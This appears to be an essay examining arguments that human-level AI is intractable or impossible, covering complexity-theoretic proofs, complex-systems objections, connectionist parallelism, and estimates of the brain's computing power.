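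### Could anyone find the right program in time?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation and that a human-like program exists, but argues that nobody could find this program in a realistic amount of time. This would be a practical limit on how people make AI systems, rather than on what the finished systems could compute.

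They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations. Each situation s is a string of n binary digits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ is human-like in that situation. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing, and ε(n) is the required improvement. This improvement can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing works 1% of the time. With n = 1,000 and ε(n) = 1/n, the program needs to succeed only 1.1% of the time. Dr Ingenia may use any method, and the probability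 that the method works can be small in the same way.

The proof that this is hard uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string of n digits with a label of 0 or 1, knows that one of two things is true, and has to decide which. Either an efficient program of at most k digits predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

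Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this kind of puzzle is NP-hard. A fast method for solving it would give a fast method, possibly one that uses random choices, for each of a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for training human-like programs. We could use it to train a program on the puzzle's examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and then test the program on new examples. If it did better than chance, a short program that predicts the labels must exist. If many attempts all failed, almost certainly no such program exists. This would solve the puzzle quickly, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, Dr Ingenia has no fast training method.

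Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They add that dividing the mind into separate abilities won't help, because combining them would be just as hard.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the theorem is about a harder task than the one AI developers face. In the informal description, the training examples come from human behaviour, but the proof requires a training method that works for examples from any source a fast program could imitate. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such source, which computer scientists already believed. It doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

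Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels on photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones.

Real data have structure that makes them easier to learn. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images contain shapes made of smaller shapes. Engineers can build a learning system that suits this structure, even if it would do badly on arbitrary data. An NP-hard problem can also have many easy cases. Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions is NP-hard in general, but easy if each condition involves only two values.

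Hirahara's result gives another reason for doubt. In the puzzle's hard cases, the ordinary method for solving linear equations easily finds a rule that fits the examples, taking roughly a billion operations for strings of 1,000 digits. The hard part is deciding whether a short enough program could express such a rule. An AI company that already has a working program has little reason to care whether a much shorter one exists.

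Van Rooij has stressed publicly that the theorem covers only examples that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is too weak, because it still allows labels produced by cryptographic functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern. Nobody has shown that human behaviour naturally contains anything like this.

A defender could respond that people can follow any algorithm, including one that scrambles its input. But people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper for most such algorithms. If the training examples included what they wrote down, the pattern might be much easier to learn. The training data may also contain computer code for the same algorithm. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that human-like AI is infeasible.

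Current systems also seem to meet the theorem's low standard on ordinary text. GPT-2 chooses each token from about 50,000 possibilities, so random guessing would match the next token in a human text about once in 50,000 attempts, and the model does far better. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that this success won't extend to more complex situations. But their theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations get longer, and doesn't specify a length at which training becomes infeasible.

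Even a corrected version of the theorem would restrict human-like AI more than human-level AI, because a program could prove theorems and write software as well as people do and still behave very differently from them.

The theorem would still apply to parallel or brain-like hardware. If training took 2ⁿ steps for situations of n digits, it would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps for situations of 300 digits. A machine with 10¹⁴ processors, about one for every synapse in a brain, would still need at least 2 × 10⁷⁶ steps.

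### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. They say nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to make it work inside a computer. The core argument is the same as in the 2022 first edition.

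Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to describe systems with seven features, which Simon (2023) goes through in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. Complex systems gain and lose parts over time, and the parts can change their functions. Several physical forces act in them at once. Their long-run behaviour doesn't follow from averages over their possible states. They draw on a steady supply of energy, so they don't settle into equilibrium. The boundary between system and surroundings keeps shifting. They are also chaotic, so a small difference at the start can lead to a large one later.

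Landgrebe and Smith argue that an AI system would have to cope with complex systems, such as the weather or the stock market, and that it couldn't model them well enough to do so. They also argue that copying human intelligence would require an accurate model of the brain, which is itself a complex system.

In reply to the argument about coping, Simon says that people don't predict complex systems accurately either. Nobody can reliably beat the stock market, and our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are computer models. If people can cope using rough models, machines should be able to as well.

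Simon distinguishes between modelling one particular system and producing another of the same type. We can't predict exactly where a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but we can simulate realistic hurricanes. In the same way, building a human-level AI doesn't require a copy of any particular person's brain.

Suppose, for example, that a program starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). A small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in ten billion ruins the prediction after about 33 steps. But for almost every starting value, a third of the numbers in the sequence are below 0.25 in the long run. A program can therefore produce sequences with the right overall behaviour even when it can't predict a particular one.

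Landgrebe and Smith could object that this rule never changes, while brains and societies do. Because the statistics of a complex system change, a program trained on past data may later fail. This is a real problem for AI systems, but people also have to learn when circumstances change, and a program can be designed to keep learning.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects to Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible" because they offer no proof like Turing's. Turing proved that no program can decide whether any given program eventually stops, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith show that present mathematics can't fully model the brain, and they cite well-known physicists who doubted that new mathematics would change this. Rapaport also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith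 rely on calls such systems "algorithmic".

A human-level machine also doesn't need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. Rapaport argues that any useful model has to leave out most of the world, because a mind that tried to consider everything couldn't act.

The book's claims about language are easier to test. In the first edition, which Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. They also say that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They still make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so one could argue that they haven't mastered language. But the book's prediction looks much weaker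 than it did in 2022.

If the argument were sound, it would also rule out digital brain-like chips, because they too would need an adequate model of the brain or of the world. Simon suggests that lab-grown clumps of living nerve cells would have all seven features. Digital systems may have them too, at least within a simulation. For example, a neural network's parameters change during training, and small early differences can lead to very different results.

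### Denning and Lewis

In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis rank machines by what they can learn. Level 0 is simple automation, such as a thermostat, which learns nothing. Levels 1 to 4 are systems that follow written rules, systems that learn from labelled examples, systems that learn without a trainer, and large groups of interacting programs. Level 5 is machines that are creative on their own, and level 6 is machines that think, understand and are conscious. Denning and Lewis found no working machines at either of these last two levels and concluded that human intelligence is probably not computable.

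This doesn't follow from the ranking. Something is uncomputable only if no program could ever do it, and the absence of such a program in 2019 doesn't prove that none is possible. The ranking also includes creativity and consciousness as further levels of learning ability, but it doesn't define what a machine at those levels could learn that machines at lower levels couldn't.

Denning and Lewis's most interesting suggestion is that intelligence depends on social life, because much of what people know is spread across their communities. If so, a computer cut off from people might never become intelligent. But language models learn from what people have written and can talk with millions of them, so this may be a reason to connect machines to society rather than a limit on what machines can do. Denning and Lewis don't think brain-like hardware would be enough either, as they expect even "biologically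 constructed machines" to fall short on their own.

### A theory in which the wiring matters

Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, distinguishes between kinds of hardware. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole, and it calls its measure of this Φ (phi). Suppose two switches copy each other's position every second. Cutting the connection stops both from copying, so the pair forms a whole. If each switch only keeps its own position, separating them changes nothing and Φ is zero.

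In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a computer's physical wiring, whatever program is running. *Consciousness* (2014), by Tononi and Christof Koch, argues that simulating a brain wouldn't make a computer conscious, just as simulating a star doesn't bend space and time around the computer. Each part of a digital circuit connects to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch expect a computer to break up into many tiny units with very low Φ. This applies to conventional hardware in general, including GPUs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that a silicon brain could be conscious if its physical structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. Brain-like hardware wouldn't automatically qualify. SpiNNaker, for example, simulates its neurons in software, so it would presumably have low Φ too.

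In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay and colleagues designed a simple stored-program computer and had it simulate a smaller network that counts as a single whole under the theory. The computer reproduced the network's behaviour exactly. But when they applied the theory to the computer's own circuits, they found small pieces with little integration instead of a single whole. Reprogramming the computer to simulate a different system didn't change this.

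The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, even though it did nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Aaronson took this implication as a reason to reject the theory, since a theory of consciousness ought to match our judgments about the clearest cases.

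Whoever is right, the theory is about consciousness, not ability. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that a system whose signals never loop back has zero Φ even if it does exactly what a conscious system does. Likewise, the computer in Findlay and colleagues' example can do everything the network it simulates can do. If the theory is correct, a conventional computer that simulated a person's brain might feel nothing but would still give the same answers as that person.

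## Does the brain's parallelism show that serial machines cannot match it?

Even if a program exists for everything people can do, a machine that takes one step at a time might need far too many steps to run it. In the 1980s, researchers who called themselves connectionists argued for this from the speed of neurons. They modelled thinking as activity in a network of simple units, with knowledge stored in the strengths of the connections between them. They used "serial" to describe the ordinary computers of the time, which had one processor and were almost strictly sequential.

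Neurons are so slow that the brain has to do many things at once. Computer parts are about a million times faster, so concluding that computers must also work in parallel requires a further premise about how many operations thinking takes.

### The hundred-step constraint

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard set out the argument in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a picture or a word in about half a second. If each response takes 5 milliseconds, only 100 can happen one after another in that time. So the longest chain of dependent steps the brain uses to recognise the picture can't be much more than 100 steps long.

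The number is rough. In half a second, a neuron could take 50 steps at 10 milliseconds each, or 500 at 1 millisecond each. The philosopher Mallon gives a range of 100 to 1,000 steps for a one-second judgment. The AI programs of the time that could do such tasks needed thousands or even millions of instructions, so the gap was large on any of these figures.

The psychologist David Rumelhart turned the observation into a rule for theories of the mind. In *The Architecture of Mind*, he says that an explanation of how people perceive, remember or understand a sentence should need no more than about a hundred elementary steps in sequence. Since these tasks seem to involve weighing many things against each other, a lot must happen within each step. Rumelhart accepts that one could build a serial computer out of neurons, but it would need more steps than that for all but the simplest tasks.

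In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the best-known connectionist work, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) compare the brain with a Cray supercomputer, which could do about 100 million multiplications a second but showed no natural intelligence. They concluded that the brain's slow, noisy parts could keep up with events only by massively parallel processing. They are right about the brain, but the Cray is weak evidence about the limits of computers, because nobody had written a program that would have made even a faster Cray intelligent.

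The hundred-step constraint limits the depth of what the brain does in a second, but not the work, which can be enormous if billions of neurons are active.

*Computational Constraints from Biology* (Feldman, 1984) adds other constraints to the small number of steps. The brain has about 10¹¹ units, each connected to fewer than √10¹¹ (about 316,000) others, and its wiring changes relatively little in adulthood. Feldman doubted that any theory based on central control, data structures or symbol manipulation would meet these constraints, because nobody could see how neurons would carry it out. This is still a conclusion about people. It would apply to computers only if they were also limited to a hundred steps, and they aren't.

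### The case for replacing serial machines

Some connectionists did apply the argument to computers. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the computer scientists Scott Fahlman and Geoffrey Hinton held that serial machines were "too weak and must be replaced by radically new parallel machines". Fodor and Pylyshyn were critics, and Fahlman and Hinton's own wording was milder. With the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, they wrote in *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* (1983) that some aspects of intelligence need enormous computing power, and that massive parallelism was "the most plausible way to deliver such power". Fahlman and Hinton's *Connectionist architectures for artificial intelligence* (1987) described connectionism as a way around the limits of conventional symbol processing, but also as "still unproven in large-scale practical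 applications".

Their examples show where parallel hardware helps. Suppose a database records that a lizard is a reptile and a reptile is an animal, and we want to mark everything that is an animal. A serial machine must visit the items one by one, so the time grows with the number of items. In a network with a processor for each item, every marked item can mark all the items directly below it at once, so the time grows only with the length of the longest chain.

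If each category has ten subcategories and there are four levels below "animal", the serial machine marks 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 items one by one, while the network finishes in four rounds. But Fahlman and colleagues themselves point out that the two take the same number of steps if the database is a single long chain, with only one item directly below each.

Danny Hillis, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the strongest claim. In a 1981 memo, *The Connection Machine*, he proposed a machine with a small processor for every item and link in a database, arguing that serial computers couldn't search the database fast enough. In his 1985 doctoral thesis, also titled *The Connection Machine*, he wrote that a thinking machine would have to process information "more rapidly than is ever likely to be possible with a conventional computer".

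Hillis used a Picasso painting as an example. People can say at once that it shows a group of people and horses. A computer would have to find the lines and regions, build a model of the objects in space, match them against known shapes, and then choose what is worth mentioning. Hillis thought that someone could plausibly write such a program, but that the fastest computers would need many days to run it.

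Hillis also noticed that raw speed didn't explain this. By the thesis's figures, a brain with 10¹⁰ neurons that each switch up to 1,000 times a second can perform up to 10¹³ switching events a second. A large computer with 10⁹ transistors that each switch up to 10⁹ times a second could perform up to 10¹⁸, which is 100,000 times as many, though the thesis gives the ratio as 10,000. Hillis attributed the computer's poor performance partly to waste. Nearly all its transistors sat idle in memory, so the actual number of events was less than 0.1% of the maximum.

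But a tenth of one percent of 10¹⁸ is 10¹⁵, still a hundred times the figure for the brain, so waste alone can't account for the difference unless the true fraction was far smaller. The two totals also aren't really comparable, because switching a transistor does much less than firing a neuron. And Hillis admitted that nobody fully understood "the algorithms of thinking", which would be enough to explain why computers couldn't describe paintings in 1985.

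### What happened to the Connection Machine

Hillis co-founded a company, Thinking Machines, in 1983 to build the computer. The first model had up to 65,536 processors, each with its own memory and working on one bit at a time. They all carried out the same broadcast instruction, each on its own data. For example, to average every point of a million-point image with its neighbours, a machine with a processor for each point would pass values right, left, up and down. It would do four million additions in the time one processor needs for four.

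In *Danny Hillis interview* (Thiel, 2016), Hillis recalled that one of his company's founding premises was that AI would need parallel computers. He took the brain as proof that large parallel computers could work well, though many people at the time believed Amdahl's law and similar results proved they never could.

The company moved away from AI within a few years. *Final Report*, a history of the company's early years written for an MIT course, found that by its fourth major machine, the CM-200, the company was selling its computers for scientific calculation and had "all but abandoned" its original focus. The next machine, the CM-5, used standard microprocessors. A web history titled *connection machine* explains that commercial chips were improving in speed faster than custom chips could.

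The failure of Thinking Machines is weak evidence on whether intelligence needs parallel hardware. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994, and Tech Monitor reported that business had dried up once customers heard it was in trouble. The usual explanation was that the end of the Cold War had cut science funding, but Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, blamed the company's management. Hillis later admitted to being "a bad business person".

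According to Hillis, the company tried neural networks on the Connection Machine and built demonstrations that could recognise a hammer or a pair of pliers, but the results were crude. Neural networks started to work well when researchers had much more data and could run them on large groups of GPUs, thousands of times faster than on the biggest Connection Machine. So a machine with tens of thousands of processors also failed at the task, because it lacked enough total computing power and data. Parallelism is one way to get more computing power.

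Hillis calls GPUs "little Connection Machines" because they also apply one instruction to many pieces of data, but says they have less of the original's special wiring for communication. This partly vindicates the thesis, since AI did turn out to need highly parallel machines in practice. However, those machines were built from GPUs, which are conventional hardware, so their success counts against the idea that ordinary chips had to be replaced by something like a brain.

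### Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the older view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a conventional program. They replied that the hundred-step constraint is about hardware and does not determine what program the mind runs. They wrote that it rules out only the "absurd" idea that the brain runs its programs in the same way as an electronic computer does.

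They support this with the example of the VAX, a popular computer of the time. It usually ran serial programs, but its hardware was full of simultaneous activity. Reading one memory location, for instance, sent a pulse through a large part of the memory. Someone who saw only the electrical activity might wrongly conclude that the program was doing thousands of things at once. Similarly, a brain full of simultaneous activity could be carrying out a train of thought one step at a time.

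Fodor and Pylyshyn also doubted that neuron firings were the right thing to count, since chemical processes in a neuron's branches work on many different time scales. Symbol-processing programs can be parallel too, and Fodor and Pylyshyn cited the Connection Machine as a serious proposal for running such programs on a large network of processors.

Chater and Oaksford (1990) answered in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that the constraint still rules out many programs for the mind. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly move 1 from the second to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 this way would take a million rounds, but most people can do it in less than a second. They must use another method, such as adding column by column, which needs only seven columns. Even if the true limit were 1,000 or 10,000 steps, it would exclude the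 counting method and any other symbol-processing program that needs millions of steps in a row.

This seems right, and it weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that the constraint "excludes nothing". A theory of the human mind has to fit the speed of the brain's parts. But the same example shows why the constraint doesn't apply to computers. A processor that does a billion operations a second can finish a million rounds of counting, at two operations each, in 2 milliseconds, so it can use a method that would be too slow for a brain.

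Chater and Oaksford were defending a research programme as well as an argument, and the programme has done well. They thought it would be hard to make symbol-processing programs fast and tolerant of errors, and that networks that learn were more promising. Today's language models are such networks. The largest version of GPT-2 passes its input through 48 layers for each token, a fairly short sequence of steps that each contain very many calculations that can be done in parallel. The connectionists were largely right about what kind of program to write, even though it ended up running on conventional chips.

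### How much happens in one step?

Counting steps is misleading unless the steps are of similar size. Mallon gives the example of clicking a "print" button. The user takes one step, but the computer then has to print every letter in the document, so the click could equally count as thousands of steps.

A single step of a neuron can take a serial computer thousands of operations. Suppose a neuron has 7,000 synapses, and in each step it multiplies every incoming signal by the strength of its synapse and adds up the results. A serial processor needs about 7,000 multiplications and 7,000 additions to do the same, or 1.4 million operations for a hundred steps. So a hundred neural steps and a million computer instructions can be the same amount of computation. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, which lowers the count, but real neurons may also do more with their inputs than add them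 up.

The comparison between a hundred steps and "millions of instructions" therefore doesn't show that conventional programs were doing something wasteful or alien to the brain. Some surely were, but we can't tell which from the step count alone. A hundred steps also aren't necessarily easy for a computer to copy, because each step may involve billions of neurons, and a serial machine has to go through all the active ones.

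### The early networks ran on serial machines

The connectionists did most of their own work on ordinary computers. Rumelhart describes the strategy as designing an abstract model of the brain's architecture, working out procedures that suit it, and simulating both on a computer. The computer updated the model's units one at a time, which works because a serial machine can simulate a parallel one.

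*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) describes software tools for specifying, simulating and monitoring such networks. *Parallel Distributed Processing* also has a chapter on a simulator. A few networks ran on parallel computers such as the Connection Machine instead of serial ones, but the theory didn't require parallel hardware.

A sceptical student once asked Rumelhart whether theories of the mind would have been different if computers had been parallel from the start. He conceded that they might have been, since thinkers have always borrowed from the technology of their time. Aristotle compared memory to a wax tablet, and Freud's theory of libido resembled plumbing. But Rumelhart also noted that a computer, unlike a wax tablet, can simulate systems that work very differently from itself.

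The connectionists still had good reason to complain about speed, because slow computers limited them to tiny networks that couldn't do much.

### People think about one thing at a time

Although the brain is parallel, deliberate thought seems to be mostly serial. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people do two simple tasks almost at once. In one version, a person hears a tone and then sees a letter. They say whether the tone is high or low, and press a key to identify the letter. If the letter appears a second after the tone, they respond to it at the usual speed. If it appears a twentieth of a second after the tone, they respond to it noticeably more slowly. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

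The psychologist Harold Pashler attributed this delay to a bottleneck in choosing a response. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds of perceiving, 150 of choosing and 100 of moving, and the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The person has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds but is still choosing a response to the tone until 250. Choosing a response to the letter therefore starts 100 milliseconds late, and the whole response takes 450 milliseconds instead of 350. If the letter appeared 10 milliseconds earlier, the delay would be 10 milliseconds longer, and experiments with short gaps find roughly this pattern.

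The bottleneck may not be a fixed feature of the brain. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues found that, after enough practice, some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay. Still, few people would expect to learn to do two difficult calculations at once.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate the rate of human thought in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so typing comes to about 10 bits a second. They got similar figures for other skills. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder who solves it blindfolded memorises the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or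 about 12 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister estimated that one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells can transmit about 270 bits a second. Each eye has 6 million of these cells, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times the rate at which people act on the information. Zheng and Meister suggest that the parts of the brain responsible for deliberate behaviour handle one thing at a time, while the parts closer to the senses and muscles work in parallel.

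The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The typist is also sitting upright, breathing and moving ten fingers accurately, and someone who trips on a pavement makes rapid corrections without deciding to. Counting this unconscious control would give a much higher rate. Zheng and Meister's figure is a better estimate for deliberate choices than for the whole brain.

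The comparison with the senses also uses two different kinds of quantity. The billion bits are what the eye's cells could transmit, including repetition between neighbouring cells that see the same patch of wall. The 10 bits are the information left in a person's behaviour once everything predictable is removed. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which already reduces the gap by a factor of more than a hundred.

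The number of bits in a decision also doesn't measure how much computation went into it. A chess player who thinks for a minute and then picks one of 30 moves has produced about 5 bits, or 0.08 bits a second. A chess program may do billions of operations to produce the same 5 bits. So the 10-bit figure is no reason to think that a slow serial computer could do what people do.

Deliberate thought is serial, which does undermine the idea that serial processing is foreign to human intelligence. Fahlman and colleagues had already suggested that, in a rule-based system, a series of massively parallel recognition steps could drive the sequential behaviour. A chess player seems to work this way, looking at one line of play after another but recognising each position at a glance. In the interview with Thiel, Hillis similarly distinguishes quick recognition, which combines a lot of weak evidence,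 from explicit reasoning, which follows chains of facts.

### What fast parts allow

The database of animals shows how much the speed of the parts matters. Suppose a neuron takes 10 milliseconds to mark an item, and a processor needs 100 instructions to do the same and never waits for data. The small database has 11,110 items in four levels, and a larger one has about 1.1 billion items in nine levels.

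| Machine | Four levels | Nine levels |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, one item at a time | 111 seconds | 129 days |
| Neurons, a whole level at a time | 40 milliseconds | 90 milliseconds |
| One processor, a million instructions a second | 1.1 seconds | 31 hours |
| One processor, a billion instructions a second | 1.1 milliseconds | 111 seconds |
| A thousand processors, a billion instructions a second each | 1.3 microseconds | 0.11 seconds |

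Even on the small database, neurons have to work in parallel, because working serially they would take two minutes to recall that a lizard is an animal. A computer from the early 1980s was also too slow, taking about a second, so the connectionists understandably wanted parallel machines. A single modern processor is about 36 times as fast as the parallel neurons on the small database, but much slower than they are on the large one.

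A brain has to be parallel because it can't swap its neurons for faster ones. An engineer with fast chips can run a small job on one processor and a large job on a thousand, or run both on one and wait longer. Whether a strictly sequential machine could keep up with a person therefore depends on the total number of operations human abilities require.

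## How fast would a strictly sequential machine have to run?

To keep pace with a human brain, a strictly sequential machine would probably need about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though this estimate is very uncertain. A fast processor core does about 10¹⁰, which is 100,000 times too slow. Training is a larger obstacle, and the estimates for it are more certain. One core would need about 3 billion years to repeat the largest training run known in 2026.

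### An estimate from the eye

Neurons don't carry out instructions, so nobody can simply count the brain's operations. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, looked instead at how much computing it takes to do the job of the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports differences in brightness within one small patch of the image, or changes over time, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each report of this kind, so matching the retina takes

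1,000,000 patches × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

Both halves of this calculation are open to question. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith objects in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different lighting, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though nobody has shown that all that arithmetic is necessary.

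Scaling up from the retina to the brain is just as uncertain. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether we compare mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by this ratio gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, while the estimates from neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

### Counting signals

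Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating this power in FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting the signals that neurons send each other. Carlsmith estimates that each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to calculate a signal's effect on the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. Multiplying signals per second by FLOPs per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

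A model must also compute when each neuron fires. If this takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the total for 10¹¹ neurons is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the same range. The brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, are mostly slower or less precise than those at synapses, so they should add little to the total.

These firing rates are on the low side. If neurons fired 1.5 to 4 times a second on average, the top of the range would be a few times higher, which is a small change given that the range already spans a factor of 10,000.

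The other three methods serve mainly as checks:

- Carlsmith's second method scales up from part of the brain, as Moravec did, but the visual cortex can replace the retina. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. Suppose the brain uses a thousandth of its capacity for this, and fully matching people would take 100 times as much arithmetic as the network does. The whole brain then comes to 10¹⁰ × 100 × 1,000 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes inputs like these as "very made-up".
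- The third method uses energy. By Landauer's principle, a rule of physics, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, and ordinary arithmetic erases at least one bit per FLOP. This isn't a strict limit on what it takes to match a brain, because the brain may not compute by erasing bits in this way.
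- The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. The research group AI Impacts used it to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, while the researcher Paul Christiano's rough comparison with a single GPU suggested 10¹⁴ or less.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a human brain does, given the right program, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Both figures are estimates of a sufficient speed. The minimum could be far lower, because a brain is only one way of doing these tasks.

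Researchers also know too little about the brain to narrow the range much. They have had a wiring diagram of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502 processor, a close relative of the one in the Commodore 64. They could observe everything in the chip but still failed to work out how it processes information.

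### A lower estimate

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound" on the computing speed needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Byrnes defines as an AI that can do science as well as John von Neumann did. The estimate assumes that people have already spent a few years making the program efficient.

Byrnes accepts Carlsmith's method of counting signals but chooses figures near the bottom of each range. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because neurons with thousands of synapses are not typical of the whole brain. He thinks 0.1 signals a second is a better guess than 1, and that 1 FLOP per signal is enough. These choices give about 10¹³ FLOP/s.

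Byrnes also thinks that copying neurons is a wasteful way to get their results. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. Similarly, an emulator that reproduced the Super Nintendo games console perfectly needed a 3 GHz computer, but less faithful ones in the 1990s ran the same games at 25 MHz, 1/120 of that clock speed.

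Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps another 100 for a program that uses the brain's methods without simulating its cells. That would reduce 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹¹, far below the stated upper bound. Byrnes admits to offering no justification for the factor of 100. The console example shows that such savings are possible, but the emulators' programmers knew what the console was supposed to do, and nobody knows this for most of the brain.

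Estimates differ mostly because of what they include. Someone who thinks a model must reproduce the detailed chemistry of each neuron will get a very high number, while someone who thinks only the underlying method matters will get a low one. Estimates also depend on the definition of success. Byrnes quotes a median forecast of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus. They were asked about a less demanding kind of AGI, but some may have been imagining a larger and cruder program.

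### Running a mind on one core

A core running at 5 GHz completes 5 × 10⁹ clock cycles a second. At two operations per cycle, it would do 10¹⁰ operations a second. This figure is generous for a strictly sequential machine, because real cores reach such rates by overlapping instructions and also spend time fetching numbers from memory.

At this speed, 10¹⁵ operations take 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, for each second of brain activity.

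| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | One second of thought | One hour of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ (with all of Byrnes's reductions) | 10 seconds | 10 hours |
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | 17 minutes | 6 weeks |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec; Byrnes's upper bound) | 2.8 hours | 14 months |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 28 hours | 11 years |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | 116 days | 1,100 years |
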